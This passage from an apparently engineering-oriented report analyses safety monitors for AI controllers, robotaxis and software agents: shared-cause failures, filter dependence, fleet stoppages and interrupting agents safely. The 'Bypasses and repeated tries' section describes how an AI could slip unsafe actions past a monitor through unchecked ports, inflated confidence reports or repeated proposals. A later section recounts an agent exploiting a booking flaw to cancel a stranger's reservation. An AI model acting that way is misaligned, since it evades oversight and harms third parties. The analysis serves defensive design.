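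For a fleet that drives a million hours a year, that is 50 accidents a year instead of one. Making the rest of the monitor a thousand times more reliable would prevent about one of the 50. The others come from *common-cause failures*, in which one event disables or misleads several parts that were meant to fail independently. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can reproduce such a failure if it shares the planner's corrupted camera stream, map or internal state.

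Separate sensors do not make the failures independent, because some situations are hard for both the controller and the monitor. Suppose one situation in ten is hard, and the controller and the monitor each fail on 1 percent of hard situations and on no easy ones. Each then fails on one situation in 1,000 overall, so multiplying their failure rates gives one joint failure in a million. But both face the same hard situations, so the true figure is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby report that careful experiments confirm that separately written programs do not fail independently. Different designs usually help, but they do not justify simply multiplying the failure rates.

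A system and its monitor can also fail together because the people who designed them shared a mistaken idea. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one rated healthier sent commands to the pumps. That day, the computer rated healthier had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The same mistake about what counts as a healthy computer therefore disabled both the pumping and the warning. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have raised the alarm much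 earlier.

### A monitor that is "possibly perfect"

Multiplying is legitimate in one case. Littlewood and Rushby developed it from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut the reactor down. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody would claim that it has no faults. The secondary channel is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning that it may be incapable of a critical failure however long it operates.

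Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple one can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple channel is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it has nothing to do with how hard today's demand is. Given p_A and p_B, the two events are therefore independent:

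P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

A hard demand makes two ordinary channels both more likely to fail. Here, it makes the complex channel more likely to fail but cannot affect whether the simple channel's design is perfect.

Assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and a doubt about one may affect the other. If the complex channel fails in a test, for instance, they may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term, C, and assume that the system certainly fails if a shared fault exists. The bound becomes

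C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates when there is no shared fault. Each quantity needs its own kind of evidence.

| Quantity | Example value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C, a fault common to both channels | 10⁻⁵ | Analysis of shared parts and of the top-level safety requirements |
| P_A, failure of the complex channel on a demand | 10⁻³ | Random tests that match real operation, with a reliable way to judge each result |
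| P_B, imperfection of the simple channel | 10⁻² | A formal specification of the critical properties, a proof that the channel meets it, and tests without a single failure |

These values give a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support the value for P_A with 95 percent confidence. Improving both P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would fall only to about 10⁻⁵ because C, the probability of a common-cause failure, would not change. UK nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failures, so an assessor who follows it cannot claim a lower failure probability for the whole system.

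In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo handle the assessors' doubts without assuming that the doubts are independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This is a weaker kind of statement because it gives no bound on the failure probability for the remaining 15 percent.

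For a monitor that watches a controller continuously, the corresponding bound on the accident rate is M + F_A × P_B, where F_A is the controller's rate of dangerous failures and M is the rate of failures caused by parts the two share. In the camera example, M is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The result suits a pump's dose limit much better than a pedestrian detector. A single missed danger proves that a monitor is imperfect, so P_B becomes 1 and the monitor does nothing to lower the bound. This applies to Yang and Wang's monitor, which missed two of 31 failures. It clearly does some good, but a safety case can claim that benefit only if the monitor's coverage is measured.

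### A better controller can weaken the monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether a monitor's coverage changes as the controller learns. They trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. Their monitor combined a laser scanner, which the controller did not use, with conventional software that triggered emergency braking.

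The 2,400 scenarios combined 150 trips, four traffic conditions and four random seeds. Each controller drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same recorded actions and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Coverage was the share of crashes the monitor prevented. The monitor could never cause a crash in this setup, which biases the results in its favour.

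| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Default | C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Default | C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

C5 was the safest driver without the monitor. With twice as many vehicles on the road, it crashed 26 percent less often than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18 percent more often when both did. An engineer who assumed that coverage measured with C2 also applied to C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic conditions, but the actual figure was 0.174.

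If a controller causes 10 dangerous situations in some period and the monitor catches 90 percent of them, one accident is left. If a better controller causes 4 but the monitor catches 70 percent, 1.2 accidents are left. The monitor catches a smaller share because the better controller has learned to avoid most of the errors that the monitor handled well, so more of the remaining errors are ones the monitor handles badly.

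Lower coverage does not necessarily mean more accidents, though. Suppose the monitor missed one of the original 10 dangers, and training removed six of the nine that it caught. Coverage would fall from 90 to 75 percent, but there would still be one accident. Accidents increase only if the new controller causes more of the dangers that the monitor misses. In principle, developers could keep the old safety case if they showed that an update does not make any kind of missed danger more frequent. That would be hard to show, because those dangers are rare and nobody has a complete list of them.

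Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their simulated car was very immature and crashed every one to three kilometres. They conclude that developers need to test the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes, which is the work that separating them was supposed to make unnecessary. A monitor that misses nothing avoids this problem because its coverage is 100 percent with any controller. The mathematical guarantees for Simplex therefore still hold when the controller changes, but coverage measured with one controller does not carry over to another.

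### Bypasses and repeated tries

If the AI can reach the actuators without going through the monitor, its own error rate matters again. Suppose one command in 1,000 goes through a maintenance port that the monitor does not check, and the AI makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours. Unchecked errors cause 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, as many as the independent monitor let through in the first calculation. A new AI with a higher error rate would cause more.

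The monitor's own rules can also create a bypass. Wan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that waives its check when the AI reports high confidence. The next version of the AI might report high confidence every time and so never be checked. Letting the AI narrow the range of permitted actions is harmless, however, since that can only make the monitor stricter.

Separation can fail even without a bypass if the monitor tests proposals one at a time. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad proposals, and the AI keeps proposing actions until one passes. If all the proposals are bad and the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts a bad one is

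- 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40 after 10 tries
- 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92 after 50 tries.

An AI can get an unsafe proposal past the monitor without trying to, because many planners routinely generate dozens of candidates. Suppose the monitor misses 5 percent of unsafe proposals. If its errors never overlap, the probability that it misses at least one is 50 percent after 10 unsafe proposals and 100 percent after 20, which is higher than if the errors were independent. If the monitor is either wrong about all the proposals or right about all of them, the probability stays at 5 percent however many there are. So a developer who replaces an AI that makes one proposal with an AI that makes 50 may greatly increase the risk without changing the monitor.

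Wan and colleagues' remedy is to certify the whole set of permitted actions. The monitor calculates this set from its own measurements, not from the AI's proposals, and engineers limit the probability that the set contains even one bad action. If that probability is 5 percent, the risk for that decision is at most 5 percent even if the AI makes a million proposals, because the AI can find a bad action only if the set contains one. Wan and colleagues prove that this probability is exactly the risk from the worst possible AI. The barrier function for the braking car already works this way, because it sets an upper limit on acceleration that repeated proposals do not change.

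The risks of successive decisions still add up. A monitor that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so an hourly risk limit of one in a million would allow each decision a risk of less than 3 × 10⁻¹¹. No statistical test of individual actions can credibly show a risk that low. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the system's state. The monitor maintains a region that contains the true state for the whole trip with probability at least 1 − Γ. It then uses a fixed calculation to permit only actions that are safe for every state in the region. The probability of an accident is at most Γ + η, where η is the remaining risk that the design-time argument, including the argument for the fallback, does not hold.

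The region has to contain the true values of all the quantities at once. A monitor that estimates 13 independent quantities, each with 95 percent confidence, gets all of them right only 51 percent of the time.

Under these conditions, developers can replace the AI without a new safety argument, even during a trip. A worse AI causes more interventions but does not raise the bound. These demanding conditions require a single monitor that cannot be bypassed, a fallback that works whenever the certificate indicates it will, and limits on the monitor's errors that hold for every possible AI. Calibrating a monitor on trips driven by one AI establishes its error rate only for that AI, as Terrosi and colleagues demonstrated. Limits that depend only on the physical noise in the sensors carry over to other AIs. Wan and colleagues offer proofs but no experiment, so it is not yet clear how many real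 monitors can meet these conditions.

### Agents trained behind a filter

The monitor can also change the controller. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. To prevent damage during training, developers often put a safety filter between the agent and its environment to correct dangerous actions. The agent then experiences the results of the corrected actions and may never learn to avoid the dangerous ones.

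Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to test this. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. To dock, the agent had to come within 20 metres of its target at less than 0.2 m/s. The team trained ten agents in each configuration from different random seeds, then tested each agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. In some configurations, they gave the agent a small penalty each time the filter intervened.

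The table gives the success rates for one learning algorithm and one type of filter.

| Task | Punished for interventions? | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes come to depend on the filter. This dependence varied with the task and even with the random seed, and penalizing agents for interventions made it less likely. Of the filters tested, a Simplex filter with a precomputed safe set worked best. The researchers attribute this to the filter intervening only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more room to explore.

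Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found a much larger effect in a harder task, where teams of three simulated robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles. When they removed the filter from agents trained with a standard algorithm, collisions occurred in 98.3 percent of episodes, although every robot reached its goal. They attribute this to two effects of the filter during training. It turns many different proposed actions into the same safe action, so the algorithm overrates the unsafe proposals, and it prevents near-collisions, so the agents never experience any. Hamilton's team had found dependence less common with this same algorithm, so the choice of algorithm offers little protection by itself.

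Developers can at least partly train away a system's dependence on its monitor. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot with both a filter and a reward for staying away from the safety limits. The robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. When Gadipudi and colleagues tried this approach, it worked nearly as well as their own method for a single robot, but teams of three robots collided in up to 67 percent of episodes. They used it with a different learning algorithm from Yang's, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair.

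Their own method learns only from the corrected actions and also trains the agents to copy the filter's response in artificial near-collisions. With local sensing, the agents had no collisions in 1,800 episodes run without a filter. The protection weakened outside the training conditions. With 16 robots instead of three, the version trained among four obstacles had collisions in 7 percent of episodes.

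Some researchers see no need to remove the dependence on a monitor. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) use the same safety filter in training and in operation, and learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid needless corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filtered agent can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. Depending on the filter is reasonable as long as it stays in place and keeps working. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only the filtered actions, so a system trained this way has to keep its filter.

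The safety case depends on how often the monitor has to intervene as well as how often it succeeds. In one set of two-dimensional docking tests by Hamilton's team, agents trained with the filter but not punished triggered it in 242 of 349 time steps on average, while punished agents did so in about one of 710. Agents trained with neither the filter nor punishment triggered it about as often as the unpunished ones once the team switched it on, so the lack of punishment seems to be the main cause of the frequent interventions. If the AI in a car came to need its monitor once an hour instead of once in 1,000 hours, a monitor that fails one time in 1,000 would allow 10⁻³ accidents per hour instead of 10⁻⁶.

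Dependence also weakens the case for failing open. In the earlier example, running unmonitored during a restart carried a risk of one in 900,000. If the AI makes errors a hundred times as often without its filter, the risk is one in 9,000. Before deciding what the system should do when the monitor fails, a designer can measure how often the trained AI makes errors without the filter by running it in simulation, as Hamilton's team did.

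## False alarms and simultaneous stops

Stopping a system whenever it cannot tell whether its monitor is working will cause many *false stops*, meaning moves to the safe state when there was no danger, even though stopping seems cautious. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag has made a false stop, even if the bag looked like a child and braking was the right decision on the evidence.

A stop after a lost link is harder to classify because the car had lost part of its protection, even though there may have been no hazard on the road. Engineers can replay the drive in simulation to see what would have happened if the car had continued to the next lay-by. If it would have arrived without harming anyone, stopping in the traffic lane was a false stop, even though the lost link was a real fault.

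### Weighing the two errors

Many monitors compare an estimate of danger with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangers but causes more false stops. Let p be the probability that there is a danger, m the harm from missing one, and s the harm from a false stop. Stopping does less harm on average when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × s, or

p > s / (s + m).

If missing a danger is 1,000 times as harmful as a false stop, the system should stop whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1 percent. If a false stop would block the only route to a hospital and is therefore 50 times as harmful as usual, the threshold rises to about 4.8 percent. The right threshold therefore depends on where the system is and what else has stopped nearby.

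Because dangers are rare, most of the stops triggered by even an accurate monitor are false alarms. Suppose one check in 10,000 involves a real danger, and the monitor misses 1 percent of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of safe situations. In a million checks, the monitor catches 99 of the 100 dangers and makes about 10,000 false stops, so about 99 percent of its stops are false.

### Letting several monitors vote

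Designers can reduce these errors by using several channels, each with its own sensors and software, and setting how many must vote for a stop. The table assumes that each channel makes each kind of error 1 percent of the time.

| Votes needed to stop | False stops | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

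If either of two channels can stop the system, it avoids a false stop only when both stay quiet, so the chance of a false stop is 1 − 0.99². It misses a danger only when both channels miss it, which has a chance of 0.01². With three channels and two votes needed, the system goes wrong when at least two channels do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

In a million checks, the two-out-of-three scheme makes about 300 false stops instead of 10,000, which is still three for every real danger. It also needs a third channel and misses three times as many dangers as the scheme in which either of two channels can stop the system. Either of the Sizewell B reactor's two protection channels can shut it down, which makes sense where a needless shutdown costs mainly money. The two-out-of-three scheme is more attractive for a walking robot that may fall when it stops.

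All these figures assume that the channels err independently. When there is no danger, a false alarm in one channel must not make a false alarm in another more likely, and when there is a danger, the same must hold for misses. Suppose a tenth of each channel's errors come from something that affects every channel at once, such as glare. The rate of missed dangers then rises from 0.01 to about 0.11 percent if either of two channels can stop the system, and from 0.03 to about 0.12 percent if two of three channels must agree to stop it. Adding a fourth or fifth channel would not remove these shared errors.

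The designers also have to decide how to count a channel that has gone silent. If a three-channel system counts silence as a vote to stop, either of the other two channels can stop the system alone, and false stops rise to 1.99 percent. If it ignores the silent channel but still requires two votes, both of the others must vote to stop, and missed dangers rise to 1.99 percent instead. This is the same choice between failing closed and failing open, applied to a single channel, and the higher error rate lasts until someone repairs that channel.

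### One stopped car and a hundred

Suppose each of 1,000 driverless cars makes one false stop a month and blocks a lane for 20 minutes. If the stops are independent, less than one lane is blocked at any moment, on average. If a shared fault causes them, all 1,000 cars stop together once a month. Each car stops equally often in both cases, so a regulator who looks only at stops per car cannot tell them apart.

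Help is also scarcer when many cars stop together. Suppose 100 cars stop on motorways, and the company has ten recovery crews that each need 20 minutes per car. If one car stopped on each of 100 days, the cars would spend a total of 2,000 minutes in traffic lanes. If they all stopped at once, the last ten would wait three hours and 20 minutes, and the total would be 11,000 minutes. At the invented risk of 1 in 1,000 per minute used earlier for a motorway lane, that means about 11 serious crashes instead of two. The real difference would probably be larger, because the crews would have to drive through the jams the cars had caused.

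A stop that passes the bystander test when one car makes it may fail when a hundred cars stop at once. A driver can steer around one stopped car, but not if another is blocking the next lane, and an ambulance that could take another street may find it blocked too.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at the dark signals, while others stopped in the middle of junctions and forced drivers to swerve around them.

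According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that choice before crossing. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Waymo then paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

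This could happen without any link failing. The helpers were working and presumably gave sensible answers, but some answers came too late. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it began to deploy its cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages, so it had little reason to expect the problem.

### How a queue of questions forms

Waymo's account gives no figures for the requests or the delays, but a hypothetical company shows how such a backlog can arise. It has 70 helpers who each spend 30 seconds on a request, so they can handle 140 requests a minute. Each of its 1,000 cars normally asks for help once every half hour, which makes about 33 requests a minute. In a blackout, each moving car asks once every five minutes. At first that makes 200 requests a minute, 60 more than the helpers can handle, so a queue builds up.

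The queue eventually levels off because a waiting car sends no further requests. At that point, about 700 cars are moving, 70 are getting help and 230 are waiting. Each request waits about 100 seconds, and 30 percent of the fleet is stopped at junctions.

But jams make scenes harder to judge. If the helpers start to need a minute per request, they clear only 70 requests a minute. The queue then levels off at 580 cars, each waiting more than eight minutes, while 350 cars keep moving. Doubling the time per request has made the wait five times as long. By then the picture a car sent with its request is badly out of date, so each request needs a time limit, and the helper needs a fresh view before answering.

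### The Wuhan stoppage

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began to receive reports of driverless cars stopped in the road (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic police officer who said at least 100 cars had stopped. The police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind.

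Passengers could open the doors, but that was little help on a fast road. One man's car stopped on an elevated road with trucks passing on both sides. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* reports that he could not get through with the SOS button and that his calls from the rear screen kept cutting off. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder, where he still did not dare to get out. Within seconds, another passenger reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and told him he could leave. The help line may have been overloaded, as Waymo's helpers were, by far more requests at once than usual.

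The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", a preliminary finding that leaves open which system failed and why. The press has offered two explanations:

- **A lost link.** iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this triggered their minimal-risk strategy, which was to stop where they were. The article gives no source. Industry analysts had suggested something similar within two days of the event, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026).
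- **A command.** Carscoops (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data, and puts the number of cars at around 200. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* credits this explanation to Nikkei Asia and Reuters and describes it as a preliminary finding of the investigation.

Neither explanation has been officially confirmed. The final report was due by the end of May, according to NOWnews, and the city's transport bureau had promised to publish its findings. But The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported on 23 July that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported on 5 September that Baidu still had not done so, although its cars had been carrying passengers again in some outer districts since August.

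The two explanations call for different repairs. If the cars lost their link, they lacked a good plan for driving without it. If engineers sent a command, the link worked and carried a dangerous order to the whole fleet. Baidu would then need limits on such orders, such as approval by a second person and a trial on a few parked cars. In either case, the cars stopped in places where a careful driver would have kept going. At least one could evidently still drive, since it later moved to the shoulder, though it is unclear whether it did so by itself or on a remote instruction.

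### Keeping the road clear

The most useful remedy is for each car to be able to leave the traffic lane without outside help, even if it has to drive unmonitored for a while. Suppose 100 cars lose their link and each drives for five minutes to reach a safe place, a total of about 8.3 hours. At one dangerous error per 10,000 hours, the rate in the earlier fail-open example, the chance of such an error anywhere in the fleet is about one in 1,200. Even if the cars make errors a hundred times as often without their monitor, the expected number of dangerous errors is 0.08, compared with 11 crashes for the cars that stopped on motorways. But moving becomes more dangerous than stopping if the fault has also damaged the car's perception, as it had in the Cruise collision, so a car should check its own sensors and the space around it before it moves.

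Staggering the response keeps cars from all heading for the nearest lay-by and blocking its entrance. While the link works, the control centre can assign each car a different stopping place and update it during the trip. This is similar to the braking plan that a monitor sends ahead of time for a car to store. Cars can also return to service in groups, so that they don't all send questions in the minute after the link recovers. A car can delay its stop only if it can drive safely in the meantime, so one that has lost its brakes' backup circuit may have to stop at once.

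The other two remedies are reserve staff and smaller fleets. At 30 seconds a request, the hypothetical company needs 100 helpers to clear 200 requests a minute, 30 more than it has. If each request takes a minute, it needs 200. Without extra staff, it could limit the fleet to 700 cars, or to 350 if requests take a minute. If better onboard software cut each car's requests from one every five minutes to one every ten, the load would fall to 100 requests a minute, which the original 70 helpers could handle at 30 seconds each. Reserve staff have to be available within minutes because the queue forms that fast, and they can't help if the link itself is down.

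### What the rules require when remote support fails

China has since adopted its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026. Regulators approved it on 30 July 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to the industry ministry's explanation in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), the standard covers Level 3 cars, whose driver must take over when asked, and Level 4 cars, which need no driver under the conditions they are designed for. It specifies when a car must begin a minimal-risk strategy and how to carry it out. It also requires the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, who would not stop on an elevated road because a phone had lost its signal.

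The final standard also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. According to iFeng's summary of the draft submitted for approval in June, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must respond reasonably using its own onboard system and may not leave the problem to the remote helper. This would rule out the behaviour that iFeng attributes to the cars in Wuhan, though the final wording may differ.

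Local rules are more specific about staff. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, summarises Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, which took effect on 30 October 2026. If a driverless car gets stuck, it must make a minimal-risk response, and the company must send someone to it within 15 minutes. Each remote safety officer may normally supervise one car, or up to three with approval. This staffing rule limits fleet size. A company with 70 officers could run at most 210 cars, which would send only 42 requests a minute in the hypothetical blackout. The 15-minute rule is much harder to meet when 100 cars stop together, because the company would need nearly as many crews as cars.

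Since 1 July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has required makers of driverless cars to keep a telephone line open for emergency services and fit each car with a two-way voice link to a remote operator. When officials send an emergency message that marks out an area, the maker has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. This rule addresses blocked streets more directly than a duty to stop safely, but it works only if the company can communicate with its cars. In a failure like the one iFeng describes, the company could issue the order on time and no car would receive it. A duty to reach a minimal risk condition does not keep streets clear in that case, because a car can meet it by stopping in its lane.

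In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, says regulators would be derelict if they didn't respond to a mishandled blackout by demanding proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power, the mobile network and the roads to the assigned stopping places at the same time, so it would test several of the remedies together.

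### When fear of false stops weakens the monitor

Pressure to avoid false stops can also make a system more dangerous. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, sensors could sound a general alarm automatically when they detected fire or gas. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told investigators in July 2010 that managers had set the alarm to "inhibited" because they did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. The sensors still sent their readings to a control panel, but a person had to decide to sound the alarm. On 20 April 2010, gas from the well exploded, killing 11 workers. Transocean, the rig's owner, defended the setting as normal practice. An automatic alarm might not have saved anyone, but it would have spared the crew one decision when they had only minutes to act.

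In March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. At about 64 km/h, the car covered about 18 metres in that second. Hard braking could have slowed it by about 25 km/h. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and was relying on a safety driver, who was looking at a phone.

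Waymo's response to the blackout involves a milder version of the same trade-off. The company is giving its cars more information about power outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer confirmations mean shorter queues, but also fewer chances for a helper to catch a mistake. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can cross safely with less help. Even if all of them had been unaided and free of dangerous errors, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 2,300. But helpers confirmed some of them, and those were probably the harder ones. A better test would be to rerun the cases in which a helper rejected the car's choice, in simulation with the new software, and count how often the car now chooses correctly by itself.

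## Safe failure for software agents

An AI agent that edits files, sends messages or moves money can cause harm by stopping at the wrong moment. That harm may be in a database or a bank account that nobody is looking at, where it would be harder to notice than a robotaxi stopped in the wrong place.

A software agent does nothing more once its model stops producing output, so whether a halt is safe depends on the condition of the systems the agent was working on. Suppose an agent opens a firewall port to copy some data, and a monitor halts it before it closes the port. The network stays exposed until somebody notices, so the halt fails the stability test. The agent has reached a safe state when no operation is half done, it holds no lock or access right that could cause trouble, and its records are good enough for a person to take over.

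### Work cut off halfway

Suppose an agent moves $10,000 between two of a company's accounts by subtracting it from one and then adding it to the other. If the agent halts between the two steps, the money is in neither account. If someone then restarts the task from the beginning, the agent subtracts another $10,000.

Halting a database migration partway can cause errors on a larger scale. Suppose an agent is converting a shop's 10 million prices from dollars to cents by multiplying each by 100. At 5,000 prices a second, the job takes about 33 minutes. If the agent is halted halfway, five million prices are in cents and five million are still in dollars. The table doesn't show which are which, because a converted $20 book and an unconverted $2,000 laptop are both stored as 2000. If the shop's software still reads the table as dollars, it charges $2,000 for the book. Rerunning the migration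 from the start multiplies the book's price by 100 again, to 200,000 cents, which is also $2,000.

If the agent's work was correct, letting it continue for another 17 minutes would have been safer than stopping it. But when a monitor halts an agent, there is usually some reason to doubt that the work is correct.

Some actions cannot be reversed. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked his agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately asked it to undo this, but it could not restore the reservation. Halting the agent just after the cancellation would not have restored it either.

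### Making work safe to interrupt

Within a single database, engineers can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the subtraction and the addition form one transaction, a halt between them cancels the subtraction.

One transaction for the whole migration might block other price changes for 33 minutes. The agent can instead write the new prices to a separate column in 1,000 batches that take two seconds each. Each batch is a transaction that also saves a checkpoint, a record of the agent's progress. If the agent is halted, it loses at most two seconds of work and can restart from the last checkpoint. The shop reads the old column until the new one is complete, and until then it has to write any price change to both columns.

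A company and its bank rarely share a database, so payments need other methods. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) recommends idempotent calls, which have the same effect whether the agent makes them once or several times. The agent attaches a unique token to each payment, and the bank ignores a second request with the same token. Nowaczyk also recommends compensating actions, such as a refund for a mistaken payment. But a refund may not make up for a missed deadline, and an email can't be taken back once someone has read it. Holding outgoing messages for a few minutes gives someone a chance to cancel them.

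A halted agent can't remove the permissions it leaves behind, but permissions with a time limit end on their own. For example, if a firewall rule that opens a port expires after ten minutes, the port closes without any action by the agent or the monitor.

Before taking an action that nobody can undo, the agent can queue a request for a person's approval and do other work while it waits. If nobody answers, the request should expire and count as a refusal. But people are poor at reviewing long streams of requests. mejba.me's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports a study by the AI company Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier caught 89 percent. It is probably better for people to review a few irreversible actions than every command.

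### A check at the point of action

An approval can go out of date before the agent uses it, because the agent may change the action or the circumstances may change. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, therefore put a check at the last point where the system can still refuse. For a payment, their design works roughly like this:

1. The agent writes out the complete payment, including the amount, the recipient and the invoice.
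2. A checker compares it with the company's rules and with the evidence those rules require, such as a confirmed invoice.
3. If everything is in order, the system issues a grant that covers only this payment, works once and expires.
4. Just before the payment leaves, the payment service checks that the grant is still valid and that the payment matches it.
5. The service marks the grant as used and makes the payment as a single step.

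If the agent gets approval for a $480 payment and then submits one for $4,800, the payment fails at step 4. The design fails closed because it never treats missing, expired or contradictory evidence as approval.

Wu and colleagues, who work for a Chinese security company, tested a small version of their design. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant led to exactly one test payment. In another 100 trials, the system tried to revoke a grant at the same moment as an attempt to use it, and every trial ended in a valid state. These results are relevant to the risk of paying twice, but the test program kept its grants in memory and was not connected to a bank. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish that the evidence is true or that the agent has no other route to the money.

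### When the checker does not answer

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building business agents, can submit an agent's actions to an outside security service. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* documents one such service. Before running a tool it has selected, the agent sends the service the user's request, the recent conversation, and the tool's name and inputs. The service checks the tool and inputs against a policy and replies "allow" or "block".

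The service has one second to reply. Microsoft says the agent assumes approval if the service misses that deadline, and Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* described the same behaviour in September 2025. CrowdStrike, however, says the response can be set to allow or block. A customer who wants the agent to fail closed therefore needs to check the setting and test it by switching the service off.

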